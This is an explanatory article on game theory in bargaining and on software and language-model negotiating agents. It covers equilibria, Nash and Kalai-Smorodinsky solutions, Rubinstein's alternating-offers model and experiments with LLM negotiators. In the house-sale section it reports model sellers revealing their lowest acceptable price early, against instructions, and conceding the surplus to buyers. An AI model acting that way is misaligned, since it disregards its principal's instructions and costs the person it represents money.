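# Game-theoretically optimal AI agents in bargaining: when they cooperate and when they exploit

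## What "optimal" means in a negotiation

Two parties bargain when both could gain from a deal and they have to settle how to share the gain. A buyer and a seller bargain over a price, and an employer and a union bargain over wages. Most models of bargaining come from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Software agents, many of them built on large language models, now negotiate on people's behalf. Designers need bargaining models to decide what such an agent should aim for, and researchers need them to judge how well it did.

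An "optimal" bargaining agent could be one that plays an equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing only its own), exploits its particular opponent's weaknesses, or holds out for a division based on a principle of fairness. In two-player poker, "optimal" has one well-defended meaning, but in bargaining these aims lead to different strategies. Two agents that are each optimal by a reasonable definition can therefore fail to reach a deal and get nothing.

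### A small game

Suppose A and B have $10 to share. A offers either an even split ($5 each) or a lopsided one ($8 for A, $2 for B). B accepts or refuses, and a refusal leaves both with nothing. The dollar amounts are the payoffs, the numbers that measure how good each outcome is for each player. A strategy is a complete plan, including responses to offers that may never be made. A has two strategies, and B has four because B must plan whether to accept or refuse each of the two offers. The table gives A's payoff first.

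| | B accepts either | B accepts only the even split | B accepts only the lopsided split | B refuses both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A offers the even split | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A offers the lopsided split | 8, 2 | 0, 0 | 8, 2 | 0, 0 |

A best response is the strategy that earns the most against what the other player does. If B accepts anything, A's best response is the lopsided offer. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. John Nash made this the basic notion of his theory in *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951), which assumes that each participant acts independently, without collaborating or communicating with the others.

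The table has three equilibria. In two of them, A offers the lopsided split and B accepts it. In the third, A offers the even split because B plans to refuse anything less. But if A offered $2 anyway, B would take it rather than get nothing, assuming B cares only about money, so the threat to refuse is not credible. Game theorists rule out equilibria that rely on such threats by requiring a subgame-perfect equilibrium, one that remains an equilibrium from every point the game could reach. The only one here is the equilibrium in which A offers the lopsided split and B would accept either offer.

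B can get more if it can make a commitment, a binding limit on its own later choices that A can see. If B commits to rejecting the $2 offer, A's best response is to offer the even split, and B gets $5.

An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no change would help one player without hurting another. Refusal is inefficient because both players prefer either deal. The $5/$5 and $8/$2 splits are both efficient, and a $10/$0 split would be too. Efficiency therefore doesn't determine who gets what, which is most of what people argue about when they bargain.

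### Where "game-theory-optimal" comes from

The phrase "game-theoretically optimal" comes from poker, where players shorten it to GTO and use it loosely as a synonym for Nash equilibrium (Acevedo, 2022, *Exploring Modern Poker Theory*). They have good reason to treat equilibrium play as the safe default, because two-player poker is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player wins, the other loses.

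Matching pennies is a simple zero-sum game. A and B each show one side of a coin. If the sides match, A wins $1 from B, and if they differ, B wins $1 from A. If A shows heads with probability p, A averages p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 dollars a round against a B who always shows heads, and 1 − 2p against a B who always shows tails. One of these is negative unless p is one half, when both are zero. Showing heads or tails with equal probability therefore guarantees A an average of zero against any opponent, and no other strategy guarantees as much. This is A's maximin strategy, the one with the best worst case, and zero is A's security level. B can likewise hold A's average to zero by showing each side with probability one half.

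That the two calculations meet at the same number is no accident of this game. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that they meet in every finite two-player zero-sum game, provided the players may randomise:

max (over A's strategies) of min (over B's) of A's payoff = min (over B's) of max (over A's) of A's payoff = v

The number v is the value of the game, and the result is the minimax theorem. An equilibrium strategy earns A at least v on average against any opponent, even one who knows the strategy in advance. *Student of Games* (2021), a paper on a general game-playing algorithm, points out that equilibria in these games are also interchangeable. If A plays a strategy from one equilibrium and B plays a strategy from another, the pair is still an equilibrium, so neither player needs to know which equilibrium the other has in mind.

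The guarantee is narrower than the word "optimal" suggests because it covers only averages, and the value of a particular seat can be negative. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) shows that an equilibrium player who alternates between the two seats cannot expect to lose overall. The player is also not guaranteed to win anything from a bad opponent. In matching pennies, a player who mixes heads and tails evenly averages exactly zero even against someone who always shows heads.

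To profit from the bad opponent, A has to stop playing the equilibrium strategy. If B shows heads 60% of the time, A's best response is always to show heads, for an average of 0.60 − 0.40 = $0.20 a round. But B can then switch to tails and win a dollar every round. *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) measures this risk with the standard metric, exploitability, which is how much more than the equilibrium value an opponent could win by playing the best response to a strategy. B's 60/40 strategy has an exploitability of $0.20 a round, and A's always-heads response has an exploitability of $1. Scientific American's *Professional Poker Players Know the Optimal Strategy but Don’t Always Use It* describes the same risk in rock-paper-scissors, where always playing scissors against someone who usually plays paper works well until that player switches to rock.

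Caen and colleagues measured how much an agent can gain by exploiting its opponent in a six-card poker game small enough for exact calculation. Their agent watches an opponent and shifts from equilibrium towards a best response. Against twelve flawed opponents, it earned on average 0.106 big blinds a hand more than equilibrium play did on the same deals (a big blind is poker's unit of betting). Nearly two thirds of that gain came from one wildly aggressive opponent. Against four of the twelve, all milder versions of their type, it did worse than equilibrium play, in two cases by more than chance would explain. So exploitation earns much more than equilibrium play against large errors but can earn less against small ones. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) describes the aim of research on "safe" exploitation as profiting from an opponent's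 errors while still securing at least the value of the game, and extends it to players who know only an approximate equilibrium.

### Why the guarantee fails in bargaining

In poker, preparing for the worst case means preparing for a competent opponent, because whatever hurts one player helps the other. This no longer holds when both players can gain. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings* divides interactions into fully cooperative, fully competitive and mixed-motive ones. Bargaining is mixed-motive because both parties want a deal but have opposing interests in its terms.

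The Nash demand game is one of the simplest models of bargaining. A and B can share $100. Each writes down a demand without seeing the other's. If the demands sum to $100 or less, each gets what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing.

Every exact split is an equilibrium. If A demands $60, B's best response is $40, since $41 brings B nothing and $39 throws away a dollar. The same reasoning covers $50/$50 and $99/$1. (There is also a silly equilibrium in which both demand the whole $100, get nothing, and neither can do better by changing alone.) So an agent with instructions to "play the equilibrium strategy" has no instructions at all. Here is what happens when each side picks one of three perfectly good equilibria and plays its part in it:

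| | B demands $40 | B demands $50 | B demands $60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A demands $40 | $40, $40 ($20 unclaimed) | $40, $50 ($10 unclaimed) | $40, $60 |
| A demands $50 | $50, $40 ($10 unclaimed) | $50, $50 | nothing |
| A demands $60 | $60, $40 | nothing | nothing |

Every demand in the table is part of some equilibrium, but only three of the nine cells are equilibria. Two agents that choose among the three demands at random collect about $31 each on average and waste about $38 of the $100.

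The safe strategy doesn't help A choose a demand. B might demand $100 whatever A demands, so A's security level is zero, and all of A's demands guarantee that same amount.

Being predictable can also help a player in bargaining. In poker, a player whose strategy becomes known can only lose by it, unless it was an equilibrium strategy. But in the demand game, a player known to always demand $80 gets $80 from any opponent who best-responds, leaving that opponent with $20. A best-responder is in this sense the easiest player to extract concessions from, so making an agent respond well is not enough to make it a good negotiator.

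One might think the trouble is only that the demand game has too many equilibria. It goes a little deeper. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, go back to a game of the economist John Harsanyi's that has exactly one:

| | B plays left | B plays right |
|---|---|---|
| A plays top | 3, 1 | 0, 2 |
| A plays bottom | 1, 4 | 2, 0 |

In the equilibrium, A plays top 80% of the time, B mixes evenly, and they average 1.5 and 1.6. If B always plays right instead, A's average drops to 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, while B's stays at 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. A could have guaranteed itself an average of 1.5 against any B by playing top only a quarter of the time. In a zero-sum game, that cautious strategy would also be the equilibrium one, but here the equilibrium strategy doesn't guarantee A its equilibrium payoff.

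When a game has several equilibria, players who each follow an equilibrium strategy can earn less than their security level, the payoff a cautious strategy guarantees. Hargreaves Heap and Seven construct a game with two equilibria, one giving the players 4 and 2 and the other 3 and 5, in which both get zero if they choose strategies from different equilibria. If each picks at random between the two, both average 1.75, whereas a cautious strategy would have secured 2. Hargreaves Heap and Seven also give games in which two cautious players do better than two equilibrium players, though neither rule came out ahead across all the small symmetric games of one type that they counted. In general-sum games, where total gains can vary, calling a strategy "optimal" requires a justification other than the minimax theorem.

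### Nash's answer: a principle of division

If equilibrium does not determine the split, a principle might. Nash (1950) asked in *The Bargaining Problem* what two highly rational people, "equal in bargaining skill" and fully informed of each other's preferences, should expect from a chance to bargain.

In its modern form, a bargaining problem has two ingredients. There is a set F of feasible agreements, each written as a pair of utilities (u₁, u₂), where a utility is a number for how much a person values an outcome. And there is a disagreement point d = (d₁, d₂), what each gets if talks fail. The parties can toss coins between agreements, so any mixture of two feasible pairs is feasible too, and F has no dents in it (mathematicians say it is convex). A solution is a rule that picks one point of F for every such problem. Nash asked for a rule that meets four conditions:

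- The chosen point is Pareto-efficient.
- If the problem looks the same from both sides, both get the same.
- Measuring a person's utility on a different scale, by multiplying it by a positive number or adding a constant, doesn't change the agreement. (Nash built this into his definition of utility, and later writers list it as a separate axiom.)
- If the parties would choose some agreement from a large set, they also choose it from any smaller set that still contains it. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

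The only rule that meets all four picks the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over disagreement, (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂).

The proof starts by setting the disagreement point to zero and rescaling both utilities so that the feasible point with the largest product is (1, 1). No feasible point can have u₁ + u₂ greater than 2, because the straight line from it to (1, 1) would then contain feasible points with a product above 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a large square that is symmetric between the players and lies on one side of the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. If the square were the set of possible deals, efficiency and symmetry alone would require choosing (1, 1). The actual feasible set is a subset of the square and contains (1, 1), so by the independence condition (1, 1) is still the choice.

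In Nash's example, Bill and Jack swap belongings without using money. Under the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. On the utilities Nash assigned them, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, and the product only 56. The two utility scales are arbitrary, so these gains don't show that Bill does better than Jack. When money is available and both value it in proportion to its amount, the solution gives each the same money profit.

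Models of the negotiation process, as well as the axioms, support the product rule. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1950) derived a solution by modelling the negotiation as a game in which each player acts independently. If players in a demand game are slightly unsure how much there is to share, the equilibria approach the Nash solution as the uncertainty vanishes. The alternating-offers model, in which the parties take turns to propose, also leads to the Nash solution when both are very patient.

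### Kalai and Smorodinsky's answer

People object most often to the independence condition. Suppose a new agreement becomes possible that would be very good for B and poor for A. Nobody expects the parties to choose it, but B might reasonably feel that having more to hope for should strengthen B's claim. Under Nash's solution it doesn't have to, and enlarging the set of possible deals can even leave one party worse off.

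Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four axioms also singles out exactly one solution. They keep the other three conditions and replace independence with monotonicity: if, for every utility A might ask for, B could now get at least as much as before, then B's final utility must not fall. As *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) sets the rule out, it starts from the best utility each side could possibly achieve, u₁* and u₂*, and picks the efficient point that keeps the parties' gains in the same ratio as those best achievable gains. Put differently, each party gets the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for:

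(u₁ − d₁) / (u₁* − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂) / (u₂* − d₂)

When the problem is symmetric, the two solutions agree. They separate when the parties value the same thing differently.

### One hundred dollars, two fair answers

Suppose A and B can share $100 if they agree on a split, and get nothing if they don't. To A, x dollars are worth x. To B, they are worth the square root of x, so $100 is worth 10 and $25 is worth 5. B is therefore risk-averse, and would prefer a certain $30 to a coin toss for $100.

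Nash's solution maximises x × √(100 − x). Setting the derivative to zero gives 2(100 − x) = x, so A gets $66.67 and B gets $33.33. B gets less than half because, at an even split, moving one dollar from B to A raises A's utility by 2% and lowers B's by only about 1%, which increases the product. Moving more money to A keeps increasing the product until the two percentages are equal, which happens when A has two thirds of the money.

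The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of their maximum utility. A's maximum is 100 and B's is 10, so x/100 = √(100 − x)/10. Setting t = x/100 gives t² = 1 − t, whose positive root is about 0.618. A gets $61.80 and B gets $38.20.

Two more rules are common in work on AI agents. The egalitarian rule equalises the two gains, and the utilitarian rule maximises their sum. They behave rather differently from the other two, as becomes clear if somebody decides to measure B's utility in units one tenth the size, which multiplies all of B's numbers by ten and changes nothing about B:

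| Rule | A's share | A's share with B's utilities multiplied by ten |
|---|---|---|
| Nash: largest product of gains | $66.67 | $66.67 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky: equal fractions of the maximum | $61.80 | $61.80 |
| Egalitarian: equal gains | $9.51 | $61.80 |
| Utilitarian: largest sum | $99.75 | $75.00 |

The egalitarian and utilitarian rules make sense only if we can meaningfully compare one person's satisfaction with another's. Someone who doubts that we can has a reason to prefer the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

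The choice of principle can determine whether the agents reach a deal. Suppose A's designer believes in Nash's axioms, B's believes in Kalai and Smorodinsky's, and each agent insists on its share. A demands $66.67 and B demands $38.20. The demands sum to $104.87, so the deal fails and both agents lose everything over a difference of $4.87, though neither was greedy or made an error. (If the principles were swapped, the demands would sum to $95.13 and $4.87 would go unclaimed.) Either agent would do far better to accept the other's principle than to lose the deal, but the one that gives way gets $4.87 less, so each would rather be known for not giving way.

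Both rules also take B's square-root utility as known, so the quality of the division depends on information that the parties themselves supply. If B can pass for someone who values money in proportion to its amount, both rules prescribe $50 each. B then gets $16.67 more than Nash's solution would give for B's true utility, and $11.80 more than Kalai and Smorodinsky's would.

### What happened when learning agents disagreed

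Something close to the hypothetical failed $100 deal has happened in the laboratory. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when two organisations train negotiating agents separately and then let them meet. In its simplest game, two players must choose the same one of two options or get nothing. The first option gives them 4 and 1, and the second gives them 2 each. The utilitarian rule favours the first option, while the egalitarian rule favours the second. Nash's rule favours deciding by a fair coin toss that both players can see, because the average payoffs of 3 and 1.5 have the largest product.

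Some agents learned to follow an explicit rule of fairness and to punish partners who defected. Others learned through a method called LOLA, which takes into account how the opponent will learn and has no built-in rule of fairness. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained separately generally cooperated when they met. In the bargaining games, separately trained agents did slightly worse than training partners if they followed the same rule, and much worse if they followed different ones. LOLA agents from different training runs had settled into different conventions, so they also did badly together. In a more elaborate game, some agents mistook a partner's use of a different fairness rule for cheating and punished it.

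The obvious fix is to make agents more flexible. Stastny and colleagues gave each agent a set of acceptable rules instead of one, and had it switch when its partner seemed to be following another. In the simplest game, coordination then failed only when the two sets had no rule in common. However, when an agent that will accept either of two rules faces one that will accept only one of them, they always end up with the stubborn agent's rule. The flexibility that makes a deal possible also lets a partner exploit the agent. These were small games, the agents had full knowledge of each other's rewards, and the researchers wrote the switching procedure by hand, so we can't infer from the experiments how often such failures would occur in commercial use. But the trade-off, which also appears in the demand game with dollar amounts instead of rules, doesn't seem to depend on those details.

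### Three meanings, and a benchmark for exploitation

"Optimal" can therefore mean at least three things for a negotiating agent. It can mean equilibrium play, which is safe in zero-sum games but elsewhere depends on the other side playing the same equilibrium. It can mean a best response, which earns the most against the current opponent if the agent has read that opponent correctly, but which also rewards opponents who can commit to not conceding. Or it can mean following an agreed principle of division, which counts as optimal mostly because the parties have agreed to it.

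Suppose that B in the $100 problem is inexperienced and will accept any amount from $20 up. A's best response is to demand $80. These demands form an equilibrium, but so does every other pair that adds up to exactly $100, so equilibrium alone gives no reason to prefer one split over another. A has taken $13.33 too much by Nash's principle and $18.20 too much by Kalai and Smorodinsky's.

Whether this counts as exploitation depends on the benchmark, which anyone making the charge ought to state. In a zero-sum game, the natural benchmark is the value of the game. If a bargaining game has a single subgame-perfect equilibrium, the benchmark can be the payoffs in that equilibrium. If it has many, the benchmark has to come from a principle such as Nash's. The disagreement point must then be stated too, because a party can shift the benchmark by making disagreement worse for the other side. Exploitation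 means taking more than the benchmark share by using the other side's errors, predictability, weakness or fear of a threat. A larger share alone isn't enough. If A gets $66.67 because both sides accept Nash's axioms, A has exploited nobody, even if a follower of Kalai and Smorodinsky thinks the figure is too high.

By this standard, a deal can be both cooperative and exploitative. An $80 to $20 split leaves both parties better off than no deal and wastes nothing, but B gets $13.33 less than it would under Nash's solution because it is inexperienced.

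## Dividing a sum by alternating offers

In the demand game every exact split is an equilibrium, partly because both players move at once. If they move in turn, most of those equilibria disappear. The simplest case is the ultimatum game, in which A proposes a division of $100 and B accepts or refuses it. If B refuses, both get nothing. Backward induction starts from the last decision, which is B's. As in the earlier $10 game, B should accept any positive amount, so A should offer a dollar.

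People don't play this way. Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze ran the first ultimatum experiment in 1982. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports that the average human offer across 37 studies is 40% of the sum. A common rule of thumb is that responders refuse offers below a fifth of the sum about half the time, giving up money to punish a proposer they consider unfair.

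With responders like these, A can make a large offer purely out of self-interest. If B always accepts $40 but accepts $10 only half the time, A averages $60 from offering $40 and $45 from offering $10. An agent that played the subgame-perfect equilibrium against people would earn less than one that made larger offers.

Affonso tested 25 language models and found that Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50%, while OpenAI's newest offered less. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) lists fifteen comparisons of models with people, including one in which stronger reasoning moved models away from human results and towards the equilibrium. In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025), 300 pairs of simulated people played ten rounds. Their average offer fell from 40.0 to 26.9, and refusals peaked at 19.0% in the seventh round before dropping to about 2%.

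### Adding counter-offers

Suppose B can refuse A's offer and make its own, A can do the same in reply, and so on. Delay must make the players' eventual shares worth less, or neither would have a reason to settle. Models usually represent this loss with a discount factor δ, the value now of one unit received a round later. Let A's be δ₁ = 0.9 and B's be δ₂ = 0.8, so waiting a round reduces the value of A's eventual share by 10% and B's by 20%.

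With a limit of two rounds, B makes the last offer and could claim the whole $100. That is worth $80 to B today, so A must offer $80 now and keeps $20. With three rounds, A makes the last offer. B would have to give A $90 in the second round and could keep only $10, which is worth $8 today, so A offers $8 and keeps $92. Carrying on in this way gives the following results:

| Maximum number of rounds | Who makes the last offer | What A keeps in the first round |
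|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | $100.00 |
| 2 | B | $20.00 |
| 3 | A | $92.00 |
| 4 | B | $34.40 |
| 5 | A | $86.24 |
| 20 | B | $68.75 |
| 21 | A | $72.50 |
| No limit | nobody | $71.43 |

Making the last offer gives a player a large advantage in a short negotiation but very little in a long one. The final row needs a different argument because it has no last round from which to start backward induction.

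It also needs more than Nash equilibrium. Ray (2006) points out in *Binding Agreements I* that any split is still a Nash equilibrium of the unlimited game, because both players can always propose that split and refuse anything worse. But these refusals are empty threats. If B expects $50 next round, which is worth $40 today, B should accept $45 now, even after insisting on $50.

Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, showed that only one division is possible in equilibrium if players cannot rely on threats they would not carry out. Here x is the share A keeps when A proposes, and y is the share B keeps when B proposes.

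1. By refusing, B can get y next round, which is worth δ₂y now. A offers exactly that much and keeps x = 1 − δ₂y.
2. By the same reasoning, B offers A exactly δ₁x and keeps y = 1 − δ₁x.
3. Putting the second equation into the first gives x = 1 − δ₂(1 − δ₁x), and therefore

x = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

When A makes the first offer, A's share x is 0.2/0.28, or 71.4%. If B makes it, A gets δ₁x, or 64.3%. Going first therefore raises A's share by about seven percentage points.

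These steps assume that A's share is the same every time A proposes, but Ray's proof does not. Let m be the smallest share A could get as proposer in any subgame-perfect equilibrium. A will never accept less than δ₁m from B, so B can never keep more than 1 − δ₁m as proposer. A can then secure at least 1 − δ₂(1 − δ₁m) by offering B the present value of that maximum. So m ≥ 1 − δ₂(1 − δ₁m), which gives m ≥ 71.4%. The mirror-image argument shows that A's largest possible share is at most 71.4%, so A must get exactly 71.4% as proposer.

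B accepts the first offer. If they waited a round and B then proposed, A would get $64.29 and B $35.71, worth $57.86 and $28.57 today. A can instead give B $28.57 immediately and keep $71.43, which is the $57.86 A would get by waiting plus the $13.57 that delay would have lost. B's share therefore depends on B's ability to wait, even though B never does. This result requires both sides to know each other's discount factors and what a deal is worth. When reservation values are hidden, delay can be rational.

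Uniqueness also holds only for two players. Ray shows that with three players and a discount factor above one half, strategies that punish any deviator by leaving them nothing can support many divisions, some of them inefficient.

### Patience and alternatives

Patience matters much more than who opens. If A and B swap discount factors, A's share as the opening proposer falls from 71.4% to 35.7%. If both have a factor of 0.9, A gets 52.6%. If A's is 0.9 and B's is 0.5, A gets 90.9%, because waiting one round would halve the value of any deal to B. There is some evidence of this effect outside the laboratory. In a study of over 25 million eBay negotiations, more patient buyers paid lower prices, according to *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026).

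Rubinstein also considered players who pay a fixed amount per round instead of losing a percentage. If the opening player's cost is lower, even by a cent, that player gets everything.

An outside option is what a party can get by walking away. Here it increases B's share only if it is worth more than B would get anyway. Suppose B can respond to A's offer by leaving and collecting $20 elsewhere. B was already going to get $28.57, so the option changes nothing. If the option is worth $40 instead, A has to offer $40 and keeps $60.

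If the same $40 enters Nash's solution as B's disagreement point, and both parties value money in proportion to its amount, they split the remaining $60 equally and B gets $70. The alternating-offers model instead gives B $40, because B can collect the alternative only by ending the talks. A payoff that arrives while talks continue, such as strike pay, strengthens B's position even if B never leaves. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995) showed that the model can again have several subgame-perfect equilibria if these interim payoffs depend on a game the parties play between offers.

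### Shorter rounds lead to Nash's solution

If the factors of 0.9 and 0.8 apply to weekly rounds, daily rounds give A 68.4% as proposer and 67.4% as responder. As rounds get shorter, both figures approach 67.9%, so A gains almost nothing by making the first offer but still gets the larger share by being more patient. If the players are equally patient, the split approaches even.

The players may also value money differently, as in the $100 problem where B's utility is the square root of the money. If both players discount utility by the same factor δ, A's opening demand is 100(1 + δ)/(1 + δ + δ²) dollars. This is $70.11 at δ = 0.9 and $67.00 at δ = 0.99. As δ approaches 1, it approaches $66.67, the amount that Nash's axioms imply.

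This isn't a coincidence of the square root. Suppose A's proposal gives the players utilities a and b, and B's gives them a′ and b′. Each proposal leaves the responder indifferent to waiting, so a′ = δa and b = δb′. Then a × b = a × δb′ = a′ × b′. The two proposals have the same product of gains and lie on opposite sides of the agreement with the largest product. As δ approaches 1 they move together, and end up at that agreement. (With unequal patience, the limit maximises a weighted product that favours the more patient side.)

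### What patience means for software

A program has no reason of its own to prefer money sooner, so the natural source of its discount factor is the person it represents. If a seller needs the money by Friday, an agent that bargains as if it could wait indefinitely may lose that seller the sale. The risk that talks will collapse can also supply a discount factor. If that risk is 5% each round, a deal next round is worth at most 95% of the same deal now. Computing charges look more like Rubinstein's fixed cost, which is a problem because a trivial difference in fees could then decide the whole division.

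Experimenters can set each player's patience by assigning a discount factor. According to *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026), GLEE, a benchmark of economic games in natural language, gives each player a discount factor per round and describes it to human participants as "inflation". Outside such games, the agent has to guess its opponent's patience, and the formula is very sensitive to the guess. As proposer, A should demand 91% if its factor is 0.999 and B's is 0.99, but 9% if the factors are reversed.

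*Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (Arnold, 2026) describes an agent built on Rubinstein's formula that competed live against people and other programs. The agent estimated opponents' discount factors from their demands. One demand raised its estimate from 0.819 to 0.92, and it made a large concession. For an agent whose own factor is 0.9, that change reduces the share given by the formula from 69% to 47%. An opponent can therefore profit by acting more patient than it is. Arnold made the agent update more slowly and, in games where the formula could produce extreme values, kept its shares between 30% and 70%. The agent finished 55th of 198 teams across bargaining and two other kinds of game. In simulations against opponents that Arnold wrote, replacing the patience estimates with fixed guesses lowered the average bargaining score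 only from 0.238 to 0.234.

Other entrants kept the theory but used it for less. *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (2026) uses equilibrium reasoning to decide which offers to accept, but not to set demands, because most opponents play near even splits and the competition ranks agents against what others earned in the same position. The agent in *How Far Can an Agent Push?* (2026) uses theory to limit its moves and chooses among them based on opponents' measured responses. Both choices make sense if the aim is a best response to the actual opponents in the competition.

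### Yudkowsky's rule for unfair offers

A responder that accepts any positive offer invites low ones, but one that refuses everything below its idea of a fair share will lose every deal with an honest partner whose idea is slightly different. To avoid both problems, Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, proposed accepting an unfair bargain only if the other side also gets less than it would from a fair one. In his example, a fair deal gives each side 12 and no deal gives each side 8. An agent should refuse a deal that gives it 9 and the other side 14, but it can accept one that gives it 10 and the other side 11, because the other side gains nothing by having insisted on its own view of fairness.

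A fixed sum of money can't shrink in this way, but the responder can reduce its expected value by sometimes rejecting offers. Suppose A offers B $4 of $10, keeping $6, and B thinks $5 is fair. If B accepts with probability just under 5/6, A expects just under $5, so A would have done better to offer $5. In general, to make an unfair offer worse for the proposer than a fair one, the responder's probability of acceptance must be slightly below the proposer's fair share divided by the amount the proposer tries to keep.

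| A's offer to B | Highest acceptance probability (B stays just below it) | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% (B simply accepts) | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $4 | 83.3% | just under $5 | about $3.33 |
| $3 | 71.4% | just under $5 | about $2.14 |
| $2 | 62.5% | just under $5 | about $1.25 |
| $1 | 55.6% | just under $5 | about $0.56 |

Most deals survive if the disagreement is small. In the earlier example, designers who follow different axioms lose a $100 deal over $4.87. A offers B $33.33 and keeps $66.67, but B thinks A's fair share is $61.80. If B accepts this offer just under 92.7% of the time, A averages slightly less than $61.80, so it gains nothing by demanding more.

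The rule costs B money whenever it doesn't change the offer. After a $4 offer, B gets $4 by accepting and about $3.33 on average by following the rule. B gains only from proposers who would have offered $4 but offer $5 because they know about the rule, so B loses money by using it with people who never find out how B decides. If all other proposers offer $4 regardless, the rule earns B more than accepting every offer only when more than 40% of proposers raise their offer to $5.

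So it matters whether the proposer believes that B will refuse $4, a threat that subgame perfection rules out. A proposer also can't learn much from a few encounters, since after four $4 offers there is still a 48% chance that B has refused none of them. A company that deploys the same agent in thousands of negotiations could build up a record that others can check, and an agent that can make its threats binding wouldn't need one. If a responder has neither, the proposer has only its word to go on, and the responder has an obvious reason to bluff. People may also read a refusal by software differently. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) argues that a machine's refusal lacks the social meaning of a person enforcing a norm. If so, it might do less to shame a proposer into a better offer, although the proposer would lose just as much money.

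Readers of Yudkowsky's post questioned whether the penalty was necessary. One alternative is to give each player the share that the other considers fair for them. In the $100 example, that would leave only $4.87 unclaimed, which is better for both players than sometimes failing to agree. Another commenter objected that A's view of fairness would then affect only B's payoff. A would lose nothing by being unreasonable, so even a slight dislike of B could lead A to claim that B deserves less. This is why the acceptance probability has to be just under 5/6 rather than exactly 5/6.

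The rule doesn't define a fair share, a gap Yudkowsky acknowledged by assuming a "magical" solution. It also has to account for what the proposer could get elsewhere. If A can collect $2 elsewhere after a refusal, and $5 is still the fair share, B must accept the $4 offer less than 75% of the time so that A earns less on average by making it than by offering a fair split.

### Language models selling a house

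*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared how four small OpenAI models and people negotiated the sale of a house. The asking price was $240,000. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000, so a deal created $10,000 of surplus. Neither side knew the other's limit. Each model negotiated against itself 100 times, and the human results came from an earlier experiment with the same house.

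Shah and colleagues fitted a curve to each side's offers. Its central price, which they call the anchor, serves as their measure of the opening position, and its steepest section gives a score for the fastest concessions. The results for negotiations in ordinary language were:

| Negotiators | Buyer's anchor | Seller's anchor | Fastest concessions, buyer / seller | Median price | Buyer's share of surplus |
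|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,500 | $229,500 | 0.39 / 0.51 | $230,000 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $225,000 | $227,500 | 0.29 / 0.49 | $228,500 | 65% |
| o4-mini | $225,000 | $226,500 | 0.25 / 0.50 | $226,300 | 87% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | $228,000 | 0.18 / 0.47 | $225,000 | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $227,000 | 0.27 / 0.51 | $225,000 | 100% |

If both sides had known each other's limits and had been equally patient, short rounds would have led to a price near $230,000, which is what people agreed on. Every model's deals favoured the buyer. The model sellers conceded about as sharply as human sellers, while the model buyers hardly moved. Sellers also often revealed their lowest price early, against instructions. With two of the models, the buyer got the entire surplus, so a homeowner represented by either would have sold at the lowest acceptable price. Prices were nearly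 the same when the two sides exchanged only numbers.

The prompts may explain part of this. Shah and colleagues published two buyer prompts for a later test, and both set a "target price" of $225,000, which is also the seller's minimum. A buyer that sticks to $225,000 under such a prompt could be following instructions rather than misjudging the bargaining range.

That later test is closer to Rubinstein's theory, because it varied time pressure and alternatives. A seller in no hurry should get a higher price than a desperate one. With details of the house and local prices in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini's median price was $225,000 in all six scenarios, whichever side was stronger. GPT-4.1-mini sold at $232,500 whether the seller was strong or weak. With o4-mini, strong sellers got less than weak ones, $226,300 compared with $235,000. The prompts described hurry and alternatives in words, without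 discount factors or dollar amounts, so the theory predicts only the direction in which prices should change. Prices mostly didn't move in that direction, and the stronger side often gained nothing from its position. These are small models from 2024 and 2025, so we can't infer from the results how current frontier models would bargain.

### When an even split wastes money

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) studies agents that negotiate through Agent2Agent, a protocol Google introduced for communication between agents. It also discusses the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting agents to tools. Both protocols govern how messages travel but don't ensure that the resulting deals are good.

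In the basic version of the task, two agents divide 100 units of A and 100 units of B. One agent values a unit of A at 2 and a unit of B at 1, and the other has the opposite values. If each agent takes all of the good it values more, both get 200. Splitting both goods evenly looks fair but gives each agent only 150, which is 75% efficient.

Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 trials per condition with each of two Llama models, always pairing a model with itself. The agents either talked freely, used a fixed format for offers, or used the format with a program that checked messages against its rules.

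| Model and condition | Deals reached | Efficiency when they agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, free conversation | 90% (about 97% after manual checks) | 75.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed format | 100% | 75.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, format and checks | 100% | 78.2% |
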